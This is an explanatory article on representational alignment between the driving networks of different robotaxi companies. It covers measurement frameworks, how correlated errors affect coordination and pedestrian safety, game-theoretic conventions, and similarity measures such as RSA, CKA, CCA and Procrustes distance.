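# Representational alignment between interacting AI systems, such as the driving networks of different companies

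## What it means for two driving systems to represent a scene alike

Representational alignment is the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree over a given set of inputs. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use the idea to compare people, animals and computer models, and machine learning researchers use it to compare neural networks. It also matters in practice when cars driven by rival companies' networks share the road, as they now do on American streets. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox each operate driverless taxis. The network in each taxi turns sensor data into numbers in a format it learned in training, and the other companies' networks cannot use that format directly.

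Two cars can both brake for a cyclist even if they represent the cyclist differently, and two cars with the same internal picture of a street can behave differently on it.

### One scene through a driving system

Suppose a cyclist is riding along a city street. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb ahead, half in the lane, and within a few seconds the cyclist will have to swing out to pass it. A driverless car is coming up behind.

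A driving system starts with sensor data, which doesn't identify objects such as cyclists. Cameras record light as pixels. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their reflections, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures speed.

The next part of the network, the encoder, turns sensor data into a representation, which is the pattern of numbers, or activations, that a network computes from an input and uses for its later decisions. In early self-driving systems, programmers decided what those numbers would record, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how newer networks learn a format instead. For each object, the network computes a vector, a list of numbers whose meanings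 are learned in training. Some of the numbers may distinguish a fire truck from a tree trunk, and others may reflect the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. For the cyclist, the list might reflect a glance over the shoulder, even if no engineer specified that feature.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the company's own account of the remaining parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs learned vectors of the kind just described and a readable inventory of objects and their attributes, which engineers can check. A vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, runs beside it to handle rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. In the van scene,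 the decoder would predict that the cyclist is about to move out, and a sensible path would keep the car behind until the cyclist is clear. The part of a system that turns a representation into an action is its policy, and in Waymo's design the decoder handles both prediction and policy. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer then checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, before the car slows down to stay behind the cyclist.

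During training, when the decoder's choice differs from the action in a recorded example, an error signal passes back through the decoder to the encoder and adjusts both. The encoder therefore keeps whatever information helped the later parts choose well, in whatever numerical form happened to work. Two companies with different sensors, recordings and later parts have no particular reason to arrive at the same form.

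### How the companies' cars differ

The systems differ first in their sensors. Waymo's current, sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and a set of external microphones, with a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). The microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026). The system also uses a detailed map. Tesla's Cybercab uses only cameras (Fortune, 2026), eight of them according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, defends the choice by saying that the cameras already supply enough information and the difficulty is in extracting it (Tesla North, *Tesla AI Chief*, 2026).

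Amazon's Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch without human controls, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The vehicle has identical sensor pods at its four corners, each with a 270-degree view, so at least two pods cover every spot around it out to 150 metres, according to Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026). The Robot Report adds that Zoox supplements cameras, lidar and radar with longwave infrared cameras, which detect heat, and with its own annotated road map.

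In the van scene, a Waymo or a Zoox measures the gap between the cyclist and the van, while a Tesla has to infer it from images. Because the cars' sensors are mounted in different places, a cyclist who is still partly behind the van may be visible to one car but not to another in the same spot.

Software design differs too, though how much is debatable. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Zoox divides the work into perception, prediction and planning. Understanding AI, however, considers the contrast exaggerated on both sides. Waymo's modules also train end to end, with error signals passing through all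 of them, and Wayve's own diagram of its end-to-end network contains a separate "safety expert sub-system". Most of what outsiders know about these designs comes from companies promoting their own products, so the contrast in hardware is better established than the contrast in software.

Neither contrast shows how much the resulting representations differ. A network with lidar could arrange street scenes in much the same way as one without it, and two networks with identical sensors could arrange them differently. Finding out requires a definition of similarity and a method for comparing the representations.

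### The definition and its five components

The standard definition comes from *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), some thirty researchers from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They define representational alignment as how far the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems, whether brains or machines, agree. They found that the three fields had been studying this under many different names, and they proposed a common framework with five components. Its fullest worked example, in the preprint by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), compares a monkey's brain with a human's while both look at the same pictures. The same components can be used to compare the driving systems of two cars.

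The comparison starts with the data, a set of inputs also called the probe set. For two driving systems, this might be a thousand street scenes, including the cyclist and the van. Each system must receive the same scene through its own sensors, so both sets of sensors would need to record the same moment from nearly the same place. The choice of scenes can strongly affect the result. If every cyclist in the probe set wears a bright vest, a network that responds to bright vests and a network that responds to the outline of a bicycle will look more alike than they are.

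The framework treats each system, A and B, as a function that maps an input to an internal state. For simplicity, it also assumes that the systems don't change the inputs. This assumption fails in traffic, where one car braking for the cyclist changes the scene in front of the other car. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the framework extends to such cases if states of the environment replace fixed stimuli, but most of the studies they describe use fixed stimuli.

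The measurements are what the experimenter records from each system. Recording from a brain requires electrodes or a scanner. An experimenter with access to a neural network can read its activations directly and only has to decide where to read them. For *n* scenes, a layer with *p* units in system A gives a table with *n* rows and *p* columns, and a layer with *d* units in system B gives one with *n* rows and *d* columns. The experimenter can't compare the tables number by number, because *p* and *d* usually differ and column 40 in one table doesn't correspond to column 40 in the other.

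The measured alignment between two driving systems can depend on the stage at which their activations are read. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) compares two networks that can each serve as the front end of a driving system, a vision-language model and an image-only network. Their alignment was moderate at the front end and higher at the decision stage, after both had passed through a shared planner and learned to drive, a difference that a single alignment score would hide.

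The fourth component, an embedding, is an optional step that converts the measurements into a form that can be meaningfully compared. One common choice is a table of distances between scenes. If networks A and B both place the cyclist behind the van close to a cyclist behind a rubbish skip and far from an empty street, they agree in this respect, even if their activations have nothing in common.

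Finally, the alignment function takes the two embeddings and returns one number for how well they match. Several such functions are in use, and they can rank the same pairs of systems differently.

### Measuring, bridging and increasing

Sucholutsky and colleagues sort the research by three aims. One is to measure how similar two systems' representations are without changing either system. An engineer might compare a Waymo network and a Zoox network this way to find the street scenes they represent differently.

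Bridging also leaves both systems unchanged, but it involves finding a shared space for their representations. Two cars would need this if one could see a cyclist past the van and sent its internal features for the cyclist to the other, which had no clear view. Without a translation step, the receiving network would get numbers in the wrong format.

Increasing alignment means changing at least one of the systems so that it more closely resembles the other. Companies already do this with their own systems. Waymo trains large "teacher" networks that are too slow to run in a car, then trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce their abilities. *TerraTransfer* (2026) does this more explicitly. Its teacher learned to drive in simulation, by playing against copies of itself, from clean numerical descriptions of the road and the other vehicles. Its student has to drive from camera images, so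 it keeps the teacher's decision-making part unchanged and receives new encoders for the images. Training these encoders to match the teacher requires two separate terms in the training objective. One aligns representations by rewarding the student for arranging scenes relative to one another as the teacher does, without having to copy the teacher's numbers. The other aligns responses by rewarding the student for giving each possible action the same probability as the teacher does.

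### Same representation, same response?

Response agreement is the degree to which two systems give the same output or take the same action on the same inputs, whatever happens inside them. The van scene shows that two systems can have response agreement without representational alignment, and the reverse. In the table, "same representation" means that both networks group the scene with the same kinds of other scenes. In practice, representations and responses can each be more or less similar.

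| | Same output | Different output |
|---|---|---|
| Same representation | Both networks group the scene with others in which a cyclist is about to move out. Both cars slow down and stay behind. | Both networks group the scene with others in which a cyclist is about to move out. One car stays behind; the other speeds up to pass before the cyclist reaches the van. |
| Different representation | One network groups the scene with cyclists about to move out, the other with lanes that narrow ahead. Both cars slow down. | One network groups the scene with cyclists about to move out, and its car slows down. The other groups it with cyclists who keep straight on, and its car holds its speed. |

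The lower left cell is the easiest to overlook. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare it to quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list by quite different procedures but produce the same result. The two cars in that cell would pass any test that recorded only whether they braked, but they might behave differently on the next street, where a cyclist moves out and the lane does not narrow.

In the upper right cell, the policies account for the difference. If two systems shared a policy, identical activations would produce identical actions. Cars from different companies have different policies, so identical activations can lead to different actions. A disagreement between two cars on the road therefore shows that they differ internally, but not whether the difference is in the representation, the policy or both. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary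 nor sufficient for aligned outputs. They still think it is worth studying for its bearing on behaviour, because a network's representations limit which behaviours it can easily learn, and learning those behaviours shapes the representations.

The upper left cell does not guarantee safety either. Two networks can make the same mistake, merging the cyclist into the outline of the van, and both cars can then drive on. Two cars that represent the scene correctly and respond identically can also block each other if they meet head-on at the narrow gap beside the van and each waits for the other.

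### Human perception and shared goals

Much of the research on representational alignment compares machines with people. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) illustrates the idea with a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist, who could look at the same substances but struggle to learn from each other because they categorize the world differently. The paper calls a model "human-aligned" when its representations of stimuli match people's. Models with very high or very low human alignment learned better from a few examples than those in the middle.

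Driving systems can agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) asked people and several vision-language models about unusual street scenes from Peru. The models' answers closely resembled one another, while people's answers differed from the models' and often from each other's. The paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and the models were answering questions, not steering cars. Still, the result is a reason not to take a high similarity score between two companies' networks as a sign that either one perceives a street as a human driver would.

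Representational alignment differs from value alignment, the usual meaning of "alignment" in discussions of AI, which is whether a system pursues the goals people want it to pursue. Two cars can represent the cyclist identically while their makers weigh delay against risk differently, as in the upper right cell of the table. Value alignment may still depend on shared concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a machine trying to infer a person's values from their behaviour will go systematically wrong if it lacks the concepts the person was using. For example, a system with no concept of a cyclist's need for room would misread a driver who hangs back behind one as merely slow. The argument is about machines that learn from people, so it applies only loosely to two cars whose makers specify their goals and which never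 try to infer each other's. But it does suggest that "avoid endangering cyclists" can mean different things in two networks that categorise cyclists differently.

### A question raised more than studied

Researchers working on collaborative perception were the first to raise this question for driving networks. In collaborative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data, internal features or detected objects so that each has more information than its own sensors provide. In an early, brief mention, *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that cars from different manufacturers will run different models, that this creates gaps in the data they share, and that even their confidence scores may not mean the same thing.

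In *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) write that different manufacturers' sensors and algorithms lead to incompatible feature representations. Some of the resulting failures are obvious, as when a program crashes on data in the wrong format. In what they call "silent failures", two cars run networks of identical design that learned from slightly different data, their features diverge a little, and the combined result is wrong but triggers no error message. They propose that cars exchange sentences in ordinary language instead. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that perceive and plan together, and listed alignment across vehicles among the open problems.

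All of this concerns cars that exchange data. Most driverless cars that meet on a street today come from companies that do not share internal features, and less has been written about whether those cars represent a scene alike. Asterisk compares a Waymo and a Cybercab on a wet, dark street and says they "perceive the world very differently", but does not measure the difference. Research on language models has gone further. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* tests whether pairs of models with more similar representations cooperate better, using 276 pairs that played eight games.

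## Why agreement could matter when systems meet

Human drivers coordinate with strangers, mostly without speaking, because they see roughly the same street and follow roughly the same rules. The argument for wanting rival companies' cars to agree extends this observation to driving networks in five steps.

1. Each car acts on the situation as its own network represents it.
2. In some encounters, the outcome depends on whether the cars' actions fit together, and not only on whether each action is sensible by itself.
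3. The rules that make actions fit together apply to features that a car has to perceive, such as which lane is blocked or which car arrived first.
4. Cars that represent a scene differently will sometimes perceive those features differently, and will then apply different rules, or the same rule to opposite effect.
5. Agreement in perception therefore helps the cars' actions fit together.

The argument applies even if the cars do not communicate and the companies do not cooperate. It is much stronger if "agreement" means giving the same answer to a particular question, such as which lane is blocked, than if it means having similar activations throughout two networks.

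### Two cars at a gap

In another version of the delivery van example, there is no cyclist, and the van stands half in the lane on a street too narrow for two cars to pass beside it. One driverless car comes up behind the van and another approaches from the opposite direction. Suppose the car on the obstructed side must yield, and each car misjudges which side is obstructed in 5% of such meetings, perhaps because other vehicles stand along the opposite kerb. A car waits if it judges the obstruction to be on its own side, and goes otherwise.

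If the errors are independent, meaning that one car's mistake doesn't change the chance of the other's, both cars judge correctly in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of meetings. The car behind the van then waits while the oncoming car passes. In 4.75% of meetings only the car behind the van is wrong, and both cars go. In another 4.75% only the oncoming car is wrong, and both wait, so the cars disagree in 9.5% of meetings overall.

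In the remaining 0.25%, both cars misjudge the side. Both break the rule, but their mistakes are compatible, so the car behind the van goes, the oncoming car waits, and they pass without trouble.

Independence is a strong assumption. Both cars meet the same van in the same light, and both companies may have trained on few streets like this one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems err together. They use it for language models that judge whether statements are true, but it holds for any pair of right-or-wrong judgements. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two error rates, and let r be the error correlation, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The joint error rate is

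J = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each car scores 1 for an error and 0 for a correct judgement, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both cars err, so its average is J. J therefore equals the product of the separate averages, p₁p₂, plus the covariance, which is r times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, has standard deviation √(p(1−p)).

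With both error rates at 5%, J is 0.0025 + 0.0475r. The cars disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability p₁ + p₂ − 2J, or 0.095(1−r). Since J can't be negative, r can't fall below about −0.05 here, and disagreement can't exceed 10%. But r can rise to 1, and then the cars never disagree and always get past each other, although each is still wrong about the street in one meeting out of twenty.

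### When the question is a pedestrian

Now suppose a pedestrian may be stepping out from behind the van, and each car fails to detect her 5% of the time. The cars warn each other, so she is in danger only if they make a joint error, meaning both miss her.

| Error correlation r | Gap: cars disagree | Pedestrian: both cars miss her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 6.65% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
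| 1 | 0% | 5% |

The change that helps the systems meet smoothly at the gap also makes the risk to the pedestrian twenty times higher. Gorbett and colleagues measure this effect as coverage, the share of the more accurate system's errors that the other system exposes by disagreeing, which equals 1 − J/min(p₁, p₂). In the pedestrian case, coverage is 95% with independent errors, about 67% at a correlation of 0.3, and zero at a correlation of 1. Their work concerns AI oversight, where one model checks another and the lack of an objection is taken as approval. In their tests, error correlations between language models were well above zero even when the models came from different families.

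Most rival cars do not warn each other. Without warnings, a pedestrian who has to cross in front of both cars meets an average of 0.1 cars that have failed to detect her, whatever the correlation r. A higher r concentrates the failures in fewer crossings but does not change their average number, which only lower error rates can reduce.

Two cars meeting at a gap must agree on which one should yield, and it does no harm if they agree on the wrong one. If someone might be crossing, however, the cars must be right, and a shared wrong answer is the worst possible result. Many real scenes raise both kinds of question together, and making two networks more alike would probably make their errors more correlated on both.

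Even at the gap, a shared mistake is harmless only if both cars detect the van and everyone else nearby makes the same mistake. If the cars miss the van, one of them will drive into it. If they have the rule backwards, they will surprise a human driver behind the oncoming car who has read it correctly. So in mixed traffic, driverless cars usually have to be right to agree with the other road users.

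### Seeing alike or acting alike

Which car should yield at the gap depends only on which side is obstructed, and networks with different representations can still identify the same side. Matching outputs may be enough for the cars to pass each other. An engineer could test how the cars yield at a thousand gaps without examining their activations.

This objection succeeds against the claim that cars need similar representations throughout. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest a more modest use for representational alignment, finding out why outputs don't match. If two cars' outputs keep differing at gaps, comparing their activations could show whether the mismatch starts in the encoders or in the policies.

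Comparing the networks' internal representations might also help with scenes that no test includes. If one network identifies the obstructed side from the outline of the van and the other from the painted centre line, testing their outputs on streets with marked centre lines won't reveal the difference. A measure of representational alignment might, but that would need to be tested.

Differences in representation also do not always lead to different decisions. One car might estimate a gap at 2.9 metres and the other at 3.1, but if both widths are too narrow for two cars, they will treat the street the same way. Conflicting decisions are most likely near the boundaries between categories, for example when two vans stand slightly staggered on opposite sides of the street and it is unclear whose lane is obstructed.

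Waymo and Zoox cars both use detailed maps as well as live perception. Where a rule depends on something permanent, such as a priority sign at a narrow bridge, a map entry could lead two cars to agree however differently their networks represent the bridge. But a map made in advance will not include temporary obstacles such as a delivery van.

### Braking and looking again

Real cars keep looking and can brake, unlike the cars in the gap example, which look once and decide once. If both cars go, each soon has the other in front of it and stops, so a mismatch that could have caused a collision usually causes a delay. If both wait, either can creep forward to see what happens. On this view, mismatches in perception may be common, but the cars recover from most of them.

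How much disagreement repeated looks can resolve depends on how independent they are. If every look carried an independent 9.5% chance of disagreement, three looks would all end in disagreement in fewer than one meeting in a thousand. But a car that has misjudged the obstructed side is likely to misjudge it again a tenth of a second later, since it has the same network and almost the same view. Moving would help more than looking again because it would change the view, but the car doesn't move while it waits.

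Braking can also lead to deadlock. If two cars both stop, pause for two seconds and set off again, they are still in each other's way, and robotaxis have ended up in standoffs on real streets. The objection therefore weakens the argument that agreement helps prevent collisions much more than the argument that it helps prevent deadlock.

### When two cars are exactly alike

Suppose vans are parked opposite each other on both sides of the street, and two cars of the same model arrive from opposite directions at the same moment. Each car's view matches the other's. If their networks are identical and involve no randomness, both cars will do the same thing. They will either both yield and wait for each other, or both go and meet in the middle. Their perfect agreement guarantees failure because one car needs to yield while the other goes.

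The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes an everyday version of this problem from game theory, called Telephone Tag. Two people are cut off mid-call. Each would rather the other rang back and paid, but would rather pay than not talk at all. If one rings and the other waits, the person who waits scores 2 and the person who rings scores 1. If both ring or both wait, they score nothing. Yielding at a gap is like ringing back, since each car would rather go first but going second is better than a standoff. The main difference is that if both cars go, they could collide, which is much worse than failing to reconnect a call.

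The cars need a way to take different roles. If each car tosses its own coin, they choose different actions half the time, and after a failure they can toss again. A shared signal works better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives figures for a game with the same payoffs, in which two diners prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. Each diner can expect a payoff of 2/3 in the equilibrium where they randomise separately, and 3/2 if both follow a single coin toss. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is a familiar example, because it gives each driver a role, and a driver who expects the others to obey it does best to obey it too.

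The scene can also determine each car's role. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of a contest over an object, which people can settle by letting whoever already has it keep it. On the road, the car already in the gap would go first. Such rules work only if both cars detect the same difference between them. The networks therefore still need to agree, but a similarity score could easily miss this kind of agreement. In the original example, one car should detect that the van is on its own side, and the other that the van is on the other car's side. If each network represents the street from its own viewpoint, two cars that agree perfectly about the street will be in opposite states. Showing both networks the same picture would not test for this agreement, so a better probe set would show each network the same meeting from its own end of the street.

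### Obvious places to meet

Sometimes no rule settles what each side should do when they meet. Schelling (1980; first published in 1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. In his best-known case, a husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each is trying to guess where the other will go, so they need a place that each expects the other to find obvious. Schelling called such solutions focal points, and he tested puzzles like this on small, informal samples. Asked to meet someone in New York with no place or time arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Of eight people asked to imagine parachuting into an area they knew only from a map and having to find a partner, seven chose the bridge.

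One of the puzzles required the players to end up in different positions, as cars at a gap must. One player had a sheet of paper with an X on it and the other a blank sheet. Each could leave their sheet alone or change it, and they won money only if exactly one sheet ended up with an X. Of the 22 people who started with the X, 18 left it alone, as did 14 of the 19 who started with a blank sheet. If those people had been paired at random, about 65% of the pairs would have won, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. Most holders of the blank sheet accepted a smaller prize, $2 instead of $3, because the sheets as dealt offered the only obvious division of roles.

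Which choice seems obvious depends on the person choosing. Schelling points out that most people lost in a circular field might head for the centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. A focal point also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

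A written rule specifies which feature of the road matters. Without one, two cars have to settle on the same focal point by themselves, which is a reason to care about how their networks represent the road. Suppose they meet on a country lane with one slightly wider spot where they could pass. If one network represents that spot as a distinct kind of place and the other represents it as more verge, only one car will head for it. The cars don't have to reason about each other's guesses as the husband and wife do. A shared habit of pulling into wide spots would be enough, and two networks trained on recordings of similar human drivers might both have learned it.

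### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in his 1969 book *Convention*, which analyses habits such as driving on the right. He defines a convention as a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. They have roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes, and each wants everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does. There must also be another regularity that could have done the same job. All of this must be common knowledge, in a technical sense, within the group.

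Conventions are arbitrary because each must have an alternative that would have worked as well. This is also why two mistaken cars can pass each other safely. The rule could have been "The car on the clear side yields", and for one meeting the two cars behave as if it were.

Lewis's definition takes the recurring situation as given. Drivers easily recognise that they are on an ordinary road, but two cars with different sensors and networks may classify the same scene differently. One network may classify it as a meeting at a gap, and the other as a queue behind a van that is about to move off. Even if both companies had programmed the same yielding rule correctly, the cars would then clash because only one of them applied it.

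Some of Lewis's critics have relaxed his conditions for a convention in ways that suit machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. His example is an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked the common-knowledge condition. If these critics are right, two networks can share a convention because training gave both the same habit, even if neither has any information about the other. The habit would work as long as both cars acted on it, but difficulties begin when a car's best action depends on how likely the other car is to do its part.

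### Agreeing and knowing that one agrees

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has heard privately that the teacher will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may believe she is the only one who knows. When one student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the teacher.

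Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how much can depend on this difference. In one retelling, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner wherever their favourite chef is cooking, which is restaurant A on 51% of days and restaurant B on the rest. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at the right restaurant, −4 if she goes to B alone, and 0 otherwise. Only Lizzi finds out where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

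Rubinstein proved that both women should go to A however many confirmations arrive, just as they would without email, although B seems the better choice after a few. When the chef is at A, no message goes out and Lizzi goes to A. If Joanna has received nothing, the chef is probably at A, since otherwise a message must have got lost. She goes to A as well, because she would probably lose 4 by going to B. If the chef is at B and Lizzi has sent her message but received no confirmation, either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with the slightly smaller probability (1−ε)ε. So it is more likely than not that Joanna has heard nothing and is on her way to A. Lizzi therefore goes to A too, even though she knows the chef is at B. The same reasoning then applies to Joanna when she has received only one message, then to Lizzi at the next stage, and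 so on for any number of confirmations. A later paper, *Faulty Communication*, extended the result to more realistic timing of messages and to groups of more than two.

Real people would surely go to B after a confirmation or two, and Rubinstein remarked that the result defies intuition. The philosopher Harvey Lederman traces the paradox to the assumption that both players are perfectly rational and that this is common knowledge. If a player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B regardless, a finite number of messages is sufficient. Cars may coordinate more easily than Lizzi and Joanna, because a car programmed to go after one confirmation will do so without working through the possibilities. A rival company can rely on this, but only if it knows about the program.

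Lederman also has an argument about perception, which is closer to the case of two cars that exchange no messages. Alice and Bob are looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall, and both can see that it is taller than 100 cm. Since people perceive heights only approximately, Alice has to allow that the mast may look 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, Bob has to allow that it may look 298 cm tall to Alice. After two hundred such steps, the chain of what Alice thinks Bob may think Alice may think, and so on, reaches a mast no taller than 100 cm. So it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Two cars that estimate the width of a gap with different sensors are in much the same position.

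Immerman replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, that the chain breaks if people can rule out a range of values in advance, for example because they know that someone has stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm. He thinks such cases are common. Traffic lights seem to be one, unlike the gap between two parked vans, which can be any width. A light is red, amber or green and never a shade in between, so a small difference between two cameras can't build up step by step into a different colour.

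Lederman himself holds that coordination does not require common knowledge, and game theorists have studied weaker conditions in which a high enough probability replaces knowledge. Cars can act on probabilities, but someone has to supply the figures. Suppose that a car gains one unit of time by going through the gap first, loses fifty in a clash, and neither gains nor loses any by waiting. A car that takes the obstruction to be on the other side should then go only if the chance of a clash is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the other car simply follows the rule as it perceives it, they clash whenever they disagree, whichever of them is wrong, so the chance of a clash is 0.095(1−r). With independent errors (r = 0), this is 9.5%, and the car should wait. It should go only if r is above about 0.79.

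Now suppose that two companies' cars never disagree, so that r is 1, but neither company knows anything about the other's networks. To be safe, each assumes independent errors and programs its cars to wait. The car behind the van waits because the rule requires it, and the oncoming car waits in case the other has misjudged the street. Both cars stay stopped at every gap, even though they agree about whose turn it is. To get them moving, the companies would have to measure how often their cars' judgements match, and both would need to see the result.

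## Measuring agreement between internal representations

To find out why their cars sometimes behave differently, two companies would have to compare their networks' representations, since counting how often the cars agree wouldn't explain it. Each network's activation table has one row for each scene in the probe set, so the rows correspond across networks. The columns don't, so most methods compare how each network arranges the scenes relative to one another.

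*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty measures of agreement between internal representations. The measures differ mainly in which changes to the activations leave the score unchanged.

### Four scenes and three cars

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008. It compares how far apart two systems represent the same pairs of inputs. Suppose three cars each process four scenes: a pedestrian standing at the kerb, a cyclist riding past, a parked van, and a plastic bag blowing across the road. For each car, an engineer measures the distance between the activations for each of the six possible pairs of scenes, then ranks the distances from 1 (closest) to 6 (farthest).

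| Pair of scenes | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pedestrian and van | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Pedestrian and bag | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cyclist and van | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cyclist and bag | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Van and bag | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The RSA score for two cars is the rank correlation between their columns:

1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of pairs, which is 6, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks. For cars A and B, S = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4, and the score is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. For cars A and C, S = 16 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 25 + 4 = 62, and the score is 1 − 372/210 = −0.77.

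Cars A and B both put the two people close together and the two objects close together. Car C puts the cyclist next to the bag and the pedestrian next to the van, as a network might if it sorted scenes by movement. That is a sensible way to sort a street, so the negative score doesn't show that car C is wrong. A and B could also share a mistake despite their high score. Both represent the bag as similar to a van, and if their policies brake hard for anything in that region of the representation space, both cars will brake hard for litter.

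This version of RSA uses only the order of the distances, so doubling or squaring all of them would not change the score. Other versions also use the sizes. Kriegeskorte's group measured closeness by correlating activation patterns, but an engineer can use straight-line distance instead, and the choice changes which differences between the patterns affect the score. A real comparison would also need far more scenes. A probe set of 1,000 scenes gives 499,500 distances, one for each pair.

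### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks, and it has become one of the most widely used measures. The engineer first subtracts each unit's average over the probe set. Then, for each network and each pair of scenes, the engineer multiplies the two scenes' activations unit by unit and adds up the products. The total is large if the two scenes shift the same units in the same direction. These totals form one scene-by-scene table for each network. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers.

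If X and Y are the centred activation tables of the two networks, the same score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how strongly each unit in one network varies with each unit in the other. The bottom keeps the score between 0 and 1.

If each network has a single unit, X and Y are single columns x and y, and the formula becomes

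CKA = (Σxᵢyᵢ)² / (Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

Since both columns have a mean of zero, their correlation is Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²). Linear CKA on one feature is therefore the square of this correlation, which removes its sign.

### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, is much older. It finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly over the probe set. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller network runs out of units. If that network has p units, the score is the average of the p correlations:

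(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

CCA ignores any rescaling or mixing of units that a linear layer could undo. One argument for this is that a network's next layer could undo such changes, so they needn't affect how the network operates. Kornblith and colleagues reply that the sizes of patterns are consistent across networks and affect how networks learn. They also proved that any measure that ignores these changes gives all representations the same score once a layer has at least as many units as the probe set has inputs. Comparing layers of 1,000 units would therefore require well over 1,000 scenes.

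Procrustes distance treats each network's activations as a cloud of points, one for each scene. The engineer rotates one cloud, reflecting it if necessary, until it lies as close as possible to the other. The score is the distance that remains:

min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. Engineers usually centre both clouds and scale them to the same overall size first.

These measures can disagree sharply about the same pair of networks. Suppose networks A and B have two units each. The first unit records the distance to the nearest obstacle and is identical in both networks. The second unit varies only a tenth as much. It separates plastic bags from solid objects in network A and responds to wet roads in network B, and in each network it is uncorrelated with everything else.

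CCA gives one correlation of 1 and one of 0, so the score is 0.5. Linear CKA gives 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Procrustes, converted so that 1 is a perfect match, gives 100/101, or 0.99. CCA weights the strong and faint patterns equally, while Procrustes weights the strong one 100 times as much as the faint one, and CKA 10,000 times as much.

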